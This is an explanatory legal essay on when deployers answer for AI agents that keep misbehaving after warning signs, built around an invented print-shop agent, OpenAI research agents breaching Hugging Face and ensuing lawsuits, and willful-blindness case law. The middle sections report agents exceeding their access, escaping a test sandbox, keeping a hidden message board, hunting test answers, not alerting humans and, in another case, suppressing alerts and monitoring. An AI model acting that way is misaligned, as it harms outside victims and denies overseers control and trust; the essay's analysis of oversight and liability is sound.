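# Responsibility of deployers who keep running an AI agent after warning signs

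## Who answers for what an AI agent does?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for that break the law or harm someone. A company or person who learns that their agent has done this can stop it, restrict it or keep running it. No statute addresses the last choice by name, so lawyers work out who is responsible from the law of negligence, criminal law, the law of agency and a few new provisions on AI.

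In an invented case, the owner of a print shop sets an agent to buy paper and ink from the shop's own account, up to $2,000 an order. On Monday the agent finds a client's supplier login in the shop's email and orders $4,000 of paper on the client's account. The owner sees the confirmation on Tuesday. It is the busy season and the agent saves her an hour a day, so she leaves it running with the same access. On Friday it orders another $4,000 of paper on the client's account.

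Whether she is liable for Monday depends on how she set the agent up, and on whether the shop owes the client money even if she did nothing careless. On Tuesday, she alone decided to keep the agent running, when she could have switched it off, cut its access to the inbox or made each order wait for her approval. The client cannot normally claim damages for that decision alone, since a negligence claim needs harm. But the decision will affect how a court judges her liability for Friday, which is a separate question because by then she has seen the agent do the same thing and can hardly call it unexpected. A regulator who wants a court order against a dangerous practice may be able to act before Friday.

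### The agent and the people around it

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) compares language models that produce content on request to copilots, and agents to autopilots. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) attributes the legal difficulty to autonomy, meaning only that neither the developer nor the deployer has fixed everything the system will do. A vending machine dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button, whereas an AI spam filter works out its own rules from examples. The print shop's agent is more like the filter, because nobody wrote a rule telling it to use the client's login.

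The provider builds or supplies the agent or the model inside it. The deployer, here the print shop, puts the agent to work and can stop it. The user gives the agent its tasks, and might be an employee at the counter who types that the shop is low on paper. Someone who runs a shopping assistant at home is both user and deployer. An AI company that runs its own agents internally is both provider and deployer, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when agents in its tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

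Courts have only begun to sort out these roles. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers and received navigation instructions back, while only the browser communicated with Amazon. On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". By the same reasoning, the print shop, not the agent's provider, used the client's account.

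The ruling is narrow. It concerned a preliminary injunction and the meaning of one word, and the judges expressly left tort claims open, as McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, reads the opinion as inviting closer scrutiny of what providers do to help their users. At some point the provider becomes the legal actor, but nobody yet knows where that point is. In September the full court declined to rehear the case, according to Everything-PR, so the case returns to the district court.

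The word "agent" causes confusion because in law an agent is someone who agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, which Kolt quotes, defines this as a relation between two persons. Software cannot consent in that sense and has no money to pay damages, so the victim bears the loss unless a person or company answers for it.

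Air Canada argued for something close to the second outcome. Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounted the case in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

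Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay of Stanford think the law can deal with an AI agent's conduct without making the agent a legal person, in a white paper that Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) summarise in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*. A company has no mind either, and courts have long attributed to it what its employees know and intend. Herbosch also thinks existing tort law mostly fits, though many scholars believe that AI's unpredictability upsets the ordinary rules on causation. Courts already handle medical malpractice claims in which a treatment's effect on the patient's recovery is uncertain.

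This is more convincing for compensation than for punishment. Where the law requires a guilty mind, a court can't attribute an employee's state of mind to the shop, because no employee was behind Monday's order. It has to look at what the owner herself knew and wanted.

### The ladder of mental states

American criminal law commonly ranks states of mind using the four levels in the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many states have drawn on. From most to least blameworthy, they are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Civil law adds liability without fault below these.

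| Mental state | Meaning | In the print shop |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | The owner leaves the agent running because she hopes it will charge more paper to the client |
| Knowledge | Being aware that a fact is true, as opposed to suspecting it | On Friday she watches the agent enter the client's login and lets the order go through |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk | On Tuesday she thinks it may well happen again and decides to chance it |
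| Negligence | Failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk | She takes Monday's confirmation for a supplier's mistake and never checks |
| Liability without fault | Having to pay although one took proper care | She took every reasonable precaution, and the shop still owes the client for Monday's paper |

The middle three can look much the same from the outside, because in each the owner left the agent running and a second order followed. Plaintiffs therefore look for emails and chat messages that show what the owner was thinking.

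Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains that a defendant who knows the facts that make an act criminal acts knowingly, even if she doesn't realise the act is unlawful. It therefore wouldn't help the owner to plead that she thought borrowing a login was legal. Many courts also treat willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of what one strongly suspects, as knowledge. The best-known rule of liability without fault makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but it is unsettled whether courts will extend it to AI agents. The owner might also become responsible for Monday's order by accepting it afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Some scholars would disregard mental states for AI and ask only what a reasonable deployer would have done.

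Whether there is a crime depends first on the defendant's mental state. Most ordinary criminal statutes require knowledge, some offences require recklessness, and carelessness alone usually leads only to a civil claim. Even recklessness is hard to prove against a company. According to Just Security, prosecutors in Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and accepted the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver, not the company that operated the car.

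In *People v. Knoller*, a California jury convicted a dog owner of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs in about thirty earlier incidents. The owner knew that she was not strong enough to hold them and still walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building. On appeal, the state's supreme court held that this form of murder requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. Cases against companies rarely involve warnings this specific and received this personally.

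The law is even less certain about break-ins by AI agents. The federal hacking statute requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when the intruder is a program rather than a person, according to law firms cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

In a civil case, the owner's mental state can also affect the amount of damages. Ordinary damages cover the client's loss, here $8,000 and some trouble. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter. California allows them in tort cases on clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. An owner who saw the risk on Tuesday and took it anyway might owe punitive damages if a jury also found her conduct despicable, but an owner who merely failed to think of the risk would not.

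### What California no longer lets a defendant argue

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, Civil Code section 1714.46, was enacted as AB 316 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers providers, deployers and users. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with this argument, and cited Air Canada's unsuccessful attempt as its example.

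The section removes one defence without creating new liability. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, as the committee's analysis notes. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that judges would read it as barring all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. The Senate amended the text on September 2, 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available, as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses recorded in *AB 316* (2025). The enacted text, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was partly at fault.

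So the print shop's owner cannot argue in court that the agent did it by itself. She can still dispute causation by arguing that one of the client's own staff placed Friday's order. She can also blame the provider for supplying an agent with email access switched on, or the client for sending a password by email, and a jury can take their share of the fault into account. Finally, she can argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened on Monday.

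That last argument is close to the forbidden one. The section defines artificial intelligence but not "autonomously", and a defendant who says that an agent's conduct was unforeseeable will usually rely on the same facts as one who says that the agent acted alone. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments. The owner's problem with Friday's order is simpler. She had read the confirmation of the previous order, so she can no longer say that another like it was unforeseeable.

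Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, filed a complaint against OpenAI on September 29, 2026, that cites section 1714.46 to block the argument that OpenAI's agents, and not the company, hacked Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny describes the complaint in *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The claim rests on a state computer crime law that requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly". Section 1714.46 doesn't prove that, so the plaintiff still has to show what people at OpenAI knew.

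### How strong is a warning sign?

A warning sign is evidence available to the deployer that an agent has misbehaved or is likely to. Its strength depends mostly on how closely it relates to the particular agent and the kind of behavior at issue, and on whether anyone has checked it.

A test result is usually the weakest warning sign. Suppose the owner had tried the agent on dummy orders and it once went over its limit. She would have learned that it can do so under artificial conditions, but little about how often. A published failure rate is based on many more runs. If the provider documented that one order in five hundred exceeds the buyer's instructions, every customer would have notice of the problem, though none could tell which orders would be affected.

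In a complaint, someone outside the deployer objects to particular conduct. The complainant may be mistaken or have its own interests. Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the Amazon store, and Perplexity has so far been more successful in the appeals court. Still, a company that has received such a notice cannot later claim it was unaware of the objection. An internal alert, such as an automatic message that an order has gone over $2,000, comes from the deployer's own systems and leaves a dated record. It may be a false alarm, or go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

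Once the owner has called the client and established what happened on Monday, she has a confirmed incident. She can still tell herself it was a fluke, but a repeated incident makes that very hard to believe and shows that whatever she did after the first one was not enough.

The ranking is only a rough guide. A complaint that quotes an order number can be stronger evidence than a vague alert, and a test of the agent now in use, with the same access, can be stronger evidence than a failure rate for an older model. If a real repair was made between two incidents, the first is also weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in the future.

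California's attorney general relies on signs from the top of this scale in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The office also alleges that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped their test environment. Ignoring a sign means having seen it, which points to recklessness or worse, while missing one is ordinarily negligence at most.

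## What did OpenAI know before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

Whether OpenAI ignored the warning signs or missed them depends on who at OpenAI saw what, and when. Most of what the public knows about this comes from the company, which published a technical report on August 26, 2026, with a table of events timed to the minute. Outside lawyers took part in the response to the incident, and a company facing lawsuits has reason to describe its staff favorably. The report's concessions are therefore its most useful part, since plaintiffs can quote them in court.

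### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it switched off the filters that keep its public products from doing dangerous hacking. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards on, played a smaller part.

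No customer was involved in the test, so OpenAI was both developer and deployer. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used this service to leave messages for one another. It ran on software from the company JFrog, the only outsider OpenAI might try to share the blame with.

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI found afterwards that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that made no progress searched online for a solution and inferred that Hugging Face might host it. OpenAI calls the combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew in other agents a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". This wording helps OpenAI argue that the breach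 was unforeseeable, but some of its staff had already seen agents behave in similar ways.

### The warnings of May 26 and June 27

Agents had been misusing the package service since the spring. On May 8, an agent whose task needed web pages it couldn't open tried to break through the service to the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent left the first message on the service. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone noticed either event at the time.

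The earliest warning sign known to have reached a person came around May 26, when an internal team saw disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI describes this in one sentence and does not name the team or say whom it told. The team could have alerted security staff, who could have closed the agents' route to the internet or paused the runs. OpenAI does not report that anyone did any of this, and on June 4 agents again used the service to reach an outside website.

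Exactly what the team saw would matter a great deal. Also on May 26, other agents in an unrelated research run used Hugging Face login tokens they had found on the open internet to set up a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. Still, an email showing that someone recognised Hugging Face in the traffic would be evidence of a specific warning about the later victim, rather than only a general warning that agents were getting online.

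The warning of June 27 was stronger. The evening before, agents had taken administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool then detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

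This decision comes closer than any other in the record to the print shop owner's on Tuesday. People who could have had the agents stopped knew much of what the agents were doing and let them continue. In the staff's defence, ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a burst of scanning may have looked like the test working as intended. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the staff knew of any harm outside the company. They also don't seem to have found the administrator accounts from the night before, which OpenAI says it discovered in July. But the task did not call for the agents to work through a shared service into the rest of the network, and with the filters off, containment was the main thing protecting outsiders.

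OpenAI could have stopped the run, or cut the agents off from the package service while someone searched it. A search might well have found the new accounts. Instead, the agents kept control for another week, ran their own code on the service from June 29, and used it so heavily that it crashed late on July 4.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the June responders knew what the other team had seen in May. If they didn't, each group had seen only one odd event, although the company as a whole had seen two. Courts disagree on whether a company counts as knowing everything its employees separately know.

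### The compromise of July 5 and the restart

On July 5, an alert brought responders back to the package service. This time they found an unauthorised user account and scripts that could run commands, which meant someone had taken over the service. They took it offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the routes the agents had exploited and limited what agents could request. It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7.

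So by July 5 people at OpenAI knew of a break-in to one of the company's own systems. The decision to revoke the agents' credentials suggests they also knew the agents had done it. It is less clear how much their superiors understood. OpenAI writes that the message board, and the significance of the agents' communications, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Either nobody told the leaders about the finding, or they heard of it and didn't see why it mattered.

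That concession helps OpenAI against a plaintiff who has to prove that senior people knew what the agents were doing. It hurts OpenAI if the plaintiff only has to prove carelessness, because the plaintiff can then ask why a company testing hacking agents without filters had no reliable way to pass such a finding from on-call staff to the people in charge.

The leaders could have kept the cyber tests off until someone had explained how separate agents came to act together, or restarted with a few closely monitored agents. OpenAI lists repairs to the service and its access rules during those two days, but none to the agents. Whether those repairs justified a restart is debatable.

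Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The later break-in used a flaw that the repairs had not addressed. According to OpenAI, the agents that started the new board were trained during the weeks when the old board and the old route to the internet were available. The company thinks that this training reinforced this sort of improvised contact. If so, the delay in May and June gave the model time to learn this behavior, as well as leaving a security hole open.

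### From the breach to the disclosure

Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 of its server processes and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI does not report that anyone at the company noticed at the time. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer asking about its own data.

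That was another chance to stop the agents, although it came too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents had got online before, and the company could have searched its logs for traffic to Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have made the connection, and the tests continued. On July 19, agents broke out of their container and took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

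An alert at 12:03 UTC that day led responders back to ExploitGym. They began stopping the runs at 17:37 and had blocked all new ones by July 20. On July 20, they also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21 and stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25.

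The response on July 19 took five and a half hours from alert to shutdown. A similar response on June 27 would have ended that run two weeks before the breach, though agents in some other run might have found the same way out.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It doesn't specify which signals, and "could have" is weaker than "should have". A plaintiff alleging negligence still has to show that the June 27 advice was poor when it was given. The company also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

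### What LASST has to prove

The plaintiffs in the two California lawsuits take many of their facts from OpenAI's own account. The two sides mostly disagree about how to interpret those facts.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Staff saw disallowed internet access in May and advised against the need to stop a run on June 27 | OpenAI reports both |
| Cyber tests resumed on July 7, two days after responders found a serious compromise | OpenAI reports it |
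| About 700 agents took part in the attack | LASST alleges it |
| OpenAI knowingly caused the break-in | LASST alleges it; OpenAI says the suit has no merit |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state alleges that OpenAI admitted this to its investigators |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about safety | The state alleges it |

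Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI and its affiliated foundation in San Francisco on September 29. Its claim rests on Penal Code section 502, California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes access to one. Bot Mutiny explains that LASST brings the claim through the state's Unfair Competition Law, so it must show that it was itself injured. LASST says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach. OpenAI can argue that this is not enough, and if a court agreed, it would not decide what the company knew.

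The word "causes" fits a company whose agents carried out the access, and Civil Code section 1714.46 bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents acted alone. "Knowingly" is harder to apply. OpenAI knew that it was running hacking agents. From late May, some of its staff knew that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't, and from July 5, others knew of a break-in to an internal system. The public record contains no sign that anyone knew of the access to Hugging Face before July 20, a week after it ended.

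LASST therefore needs a court to accept that knowledge of something more general than this break-in is enough. That appears to be why it argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok without proper safeguards", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The record supports part of this. Staff knew that agents were misbehaving and that the filters were off, but OpenAI has not said that anyone knew how many agents were involved. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST puts the number that used the hidden channel at about 1,200.

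METR, a research nonprofit that reviewed the incident at OpenAI's invitation, found that agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning, and that the agents did not try to notify any human. LASST quotes both findings in its complaint. They are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew, and the lack of any notice to humans even helps the company, but they are better evidence of what it could have found out. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning mainly in internal coding agents and less in research runs like these.

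The complaint also lists other attacks, including one in May on RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and others on Australian government websites. Bot Mutiny dates an agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal to June. These attacks happened before the Hugging Face breach but became known after it. They help show that the agents were dangerous, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in early July unless someone at the company had noticed them by then.

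LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. Because the order, like the statute, would use the word "knowingly", OpenAI could defend itself after a future break-in by saying that nobody had noticed it. Hugging Face, the more obvious plaintiff, is not part of the case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for its inaction. The case appears to be the first public one that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems, according to CNBC reporting cited by Constantin.

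OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the breach "a serious incident" and said the company had taken several actions in response, but he rejected the lawsuit entirely.

### The state's broader claim

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. On this theory, what OpenAI knew about its models and its sandbox matters much more than whether anyone expected Hugging Face to be the target.

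The state's two legal claims fit that theory. In California, a public nuisance is roughly something that harms health or interferes with the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state can ask a court to end it without showing that the defendant knew of each victim in advance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and here the state relies on OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models under strict control. Bonta wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

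A nuisance claim is easier to sustain against a continuing danger than against a single accident, which explains why the 80 losses of control feature so prominently. The number is weak evidence of prior knowledge until the state shows how many of the incidents happened before July and when OpenAI's staff learned of them. Ten incidents that staff had discussed in June would make the July 7 restart very hard to defend, while 80 that the company found in its logs in September would prove only poor monitoring.

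Bonta also cites OpenAI's announcement in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The announcement came three months later, so it doesn't show what OpenAI knew in July, but it supports the request for a court order, which depends on the risk of further incidents.

The California Attorney General and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company found out. The Attorney General says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's report says the company's own alert came first, on July 19, and that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. The state's account suggests that OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack, rather than detecting it late as OpenAI's report suggests.

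Internal messages from late May to July 7 would show much of what OpenAI knew. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the state can seek the messages in which staff discussed the June 27 advice and the restart. Those messages might show that OpenAI made a careful decision that turned out badly, or that someone raised a concern and was overruled.

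Other authorities are pursuing OpenAI too. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the breach. The case is about ChatGPT, and the state accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On September 28, Florida asked in that case for a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reported. Fifteen state attorneys general had also become involved by the end of September, according to Constantin. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

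Pusateri responded to California's suit by saying that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it fits poorly with the company's description of the breach as a rare and unexpected confluence of events, because a lab can be expected to plan for a problem that every major lab has identified.

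## When does refusing to look count as knowing?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", but there is no public evidence that anyone there knew of the break-in while it was happening. One option in such cases is to prove willful blindness, which many American courts accept in place of knowledge. Lawyers often call a judge's explanation of willful blindness to jurors the "ostrich instruction".

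The doctrine matters to deployers because they can easily avoid monitoring an AI agent. A company can turn off the logs or not buy a monitoring tool, then truthfully say it didn't know what the agent did. Whether not knowing protects the company depends on cases about drug couriers, a landlord and a deep fryer. Most of these cases interpret federal statutes, so a California court doesn't have to follow them when applying the state's computer crime law, but lawyers on both sides will probably cite them.

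### The car from Tijuana

The best-known case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger approached Jewell and a friend in a Tijuana bar and offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right". Jewell took the job, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment between the trunk and the back seat.

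Jewell testified that he hadn't known the marijuana was in the car. According to a federal agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He said he had found nothing and assumed the people at the border wouldn't either. At trial he admitted that he had seen a "void" in the trunk and had not investigated it. The judge told jurors they could convict if Jewell's ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. They convicted him, and the appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four.

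The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people commonly say they "know" many things they aren't completely certain of. It also worried that couriers would otherwise protect themselves by never looking closely at what they carried.

Both sides relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, accepted this definition in his dissent. But he thought the trial judge had departed from it by not telling jurors that Jewell had to be aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, or that an honest belief that it contained none would clear him. Kennedy gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico.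 The child is innocent even if he firmly intends to bring it home without finding out what is inside.

The Code limits the section to existing facts. For the results of a defendant's own conduct, which are still in the future when he acts, it requires him to be aware that the result is practically certain. The marijuana in Jewell's car was an existing fact, but on Tuesday the print shop's agent had not yet placed Friday's order. A plaintiff can therefore use the doctrine more easily for something that already exists, such as a client's password stored in the agent's memory, than for what the agent may do next. She might reply that the owner was still running the agent on Friday, when the misuse was an existing fact. No court has had to decide this for an AI agent. Whether a known rate of misbehaviour counts as knowledge of the next instance is a separate problem.

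### The landlord who never drove past

An instruction like the one in Jewell's trial can lead jurors to convict someone who was merely careless. The Seventh Circuit tried to prevent that in *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990). Nicholas Janis, a gambler, had rented out a small house near Chicago at the request of a bookmaker he knew, and the bookmaker's organisation used it to take bets by telephone. Janis knew that the man who often paid the rent was an aide to the head of the organisation. The house was a short way down a side street off the road Janis took to work, and prosecutors pointed out that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on.

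Judge Richard Posner held that this did not justify the instruction. Janis "failed to display curiosity", but he did nothing to avoid learning the truth. The outcome would have been different if the house had stood on the main road and Janis had changed his route to avoid seeing it. Posner wrote that ostriches "are not merely careless birds". The court sent the case back for a new trial on whether Janis had actually known.

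Posner made one exception, which lets prosecutors rely on purely mental avoidance, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was a man who must have believed that some scotch was stolen and resolutely refused to find out for sure. But a person who suppresses his curiosity behaves exactly like a person who has none, so jurors can only guess which one the defendant is, based on how obvious the signs were.

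Later decisions seem to depend on that. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Macias* summarises a case in which the trial court was wrong to give the instruction against a man who transported money for someone else. He had taken no steps to avoid learning where the money came from, and his job didn't require him to know. But the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002) reported a decision that upheld the instruction against two gun sellers who asked no follow-up questions despite signs that customers were buying for other people. One had testified that he would ask nothing more if a customer with the right card said he was buying the guns for himself.

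The Ninth Circuit (2016) applied the same reasoning as in the gun case in an unpublished ruling, which does not bind later courts. Strangers had offered a man $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode with others for hours to a deserted beach at midnight, while people in the van talked about unloading marijuana. The judges thought a jury could treat his failure to inquire as deliberate ignorance. Prosecutors still get the deliberate ignorance instruction in ordinary fraud cases. In August 2026 an appeals court approved its use against a chiropractor who had billed Medicare for a temporary adhesive pain device as if it were a surgical implant, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026).

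### Does the reason for not looking matter?

Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson with her mother and other relatives when border agents stopped her and noticed a strong smell of perfume. They found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, packed among dryer sheets. Heredia admitted that she had suspected drugs because her mother, who had no job, was nervous and carrying a lot of cash. She said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

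Heredia argued that prosecutors should have to prove that she stayed ignorant in order to have a defence later, as appeals courts in three other regions required. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Carmen Denise Heredia* (2007) required them to prove only that she was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs and deliberately avoided learning the truth. The majority thought that the word "deliberately" already protected people with a good excuse, such as a driver who cannot safely stop the car and so has no real choice about staying ignorant. It upheld her conviction because jurors could have disbelieved her about when she became suspicious or why she drove on.

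Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed with the result but would have required the motive. He noted that a jury could convict Heredia of knowing there was marijuana in the car. But if prosecutors had charged the aunt and called Heredia as a witness, the judge would not have let her testify that it was there, because she only suspected it.

This disagreement matters when a deployer has an innocent reason for not looking. Logs cost money to store and may contain customers' private data. A company that deleted them for those reasons would have a complete defense to a claim of willful blindness under Kleinfeld's rule, but under the majority's rule it would have to persuade the jury that the deletion was not a deliberate way of avoiding the truth.

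### The copied deep fryer

SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no U.S. patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to study whether it could lawfully sell the fryer, but did not tell him that the design was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote in a letter that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

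SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when it heard that SEB had sued Sunbeam. The appeals court ruled that it was enough that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that a patent existed, and called this a form of actual knowledge.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A* (2011), eight of the nine justices rejected that test but upheld the verdict. They held that inducement requires knowledge, and that willful blindness can supply it if two requirements are met:

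1. The defendant personally believed that the fact was very likely true.
2. The defendant deliberately did something to keep from finding out.

Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the opinion, found the appeals court's test too loose on both points. A "known risk" may be quite small, and a defendant can be deliberately indifferent to it without doing anything, whereas willful blindness takes "active efforts" to avoid knowing. Under that test, the doctrine would cover people who are only reckless.

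Pentalpha's conduct met both requirements. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many U.S. patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack U.S. markings. The justices could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to create plausible deniability.

Kennedy dissented alone, 35 years after Jewell's case. He agreed that the statute requires knowledge, but wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). He also doubted that the doctrine was necessary, because when a company hides awkward facts from its own lawyer, jurors may infer that it actually knew about the patent. A plaintiff suing a deployer that switched off its logs could likewise argue actual knowledge without mentioning willful blindness.

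The dispute was civil, but several appeals courts have since applied the two requirements in criminal cases. English and Canadian judges set somewhat different thresholds. In *The Star Sea* (2001), insurers refused to pay for a ship lost to fire, arguing that its owners had known it was unfit to sail. Two other ships in the same fleet had already caught fire. The House of Lords nevertheless found no "blind-eye knowledge", because a decision not to investigate counts as knowing only if the suspicion behind it is firmly grounded and directed at specific facts. An English deployer could use this case to argue that trouble with its other agents gave it no knowledge about this one.

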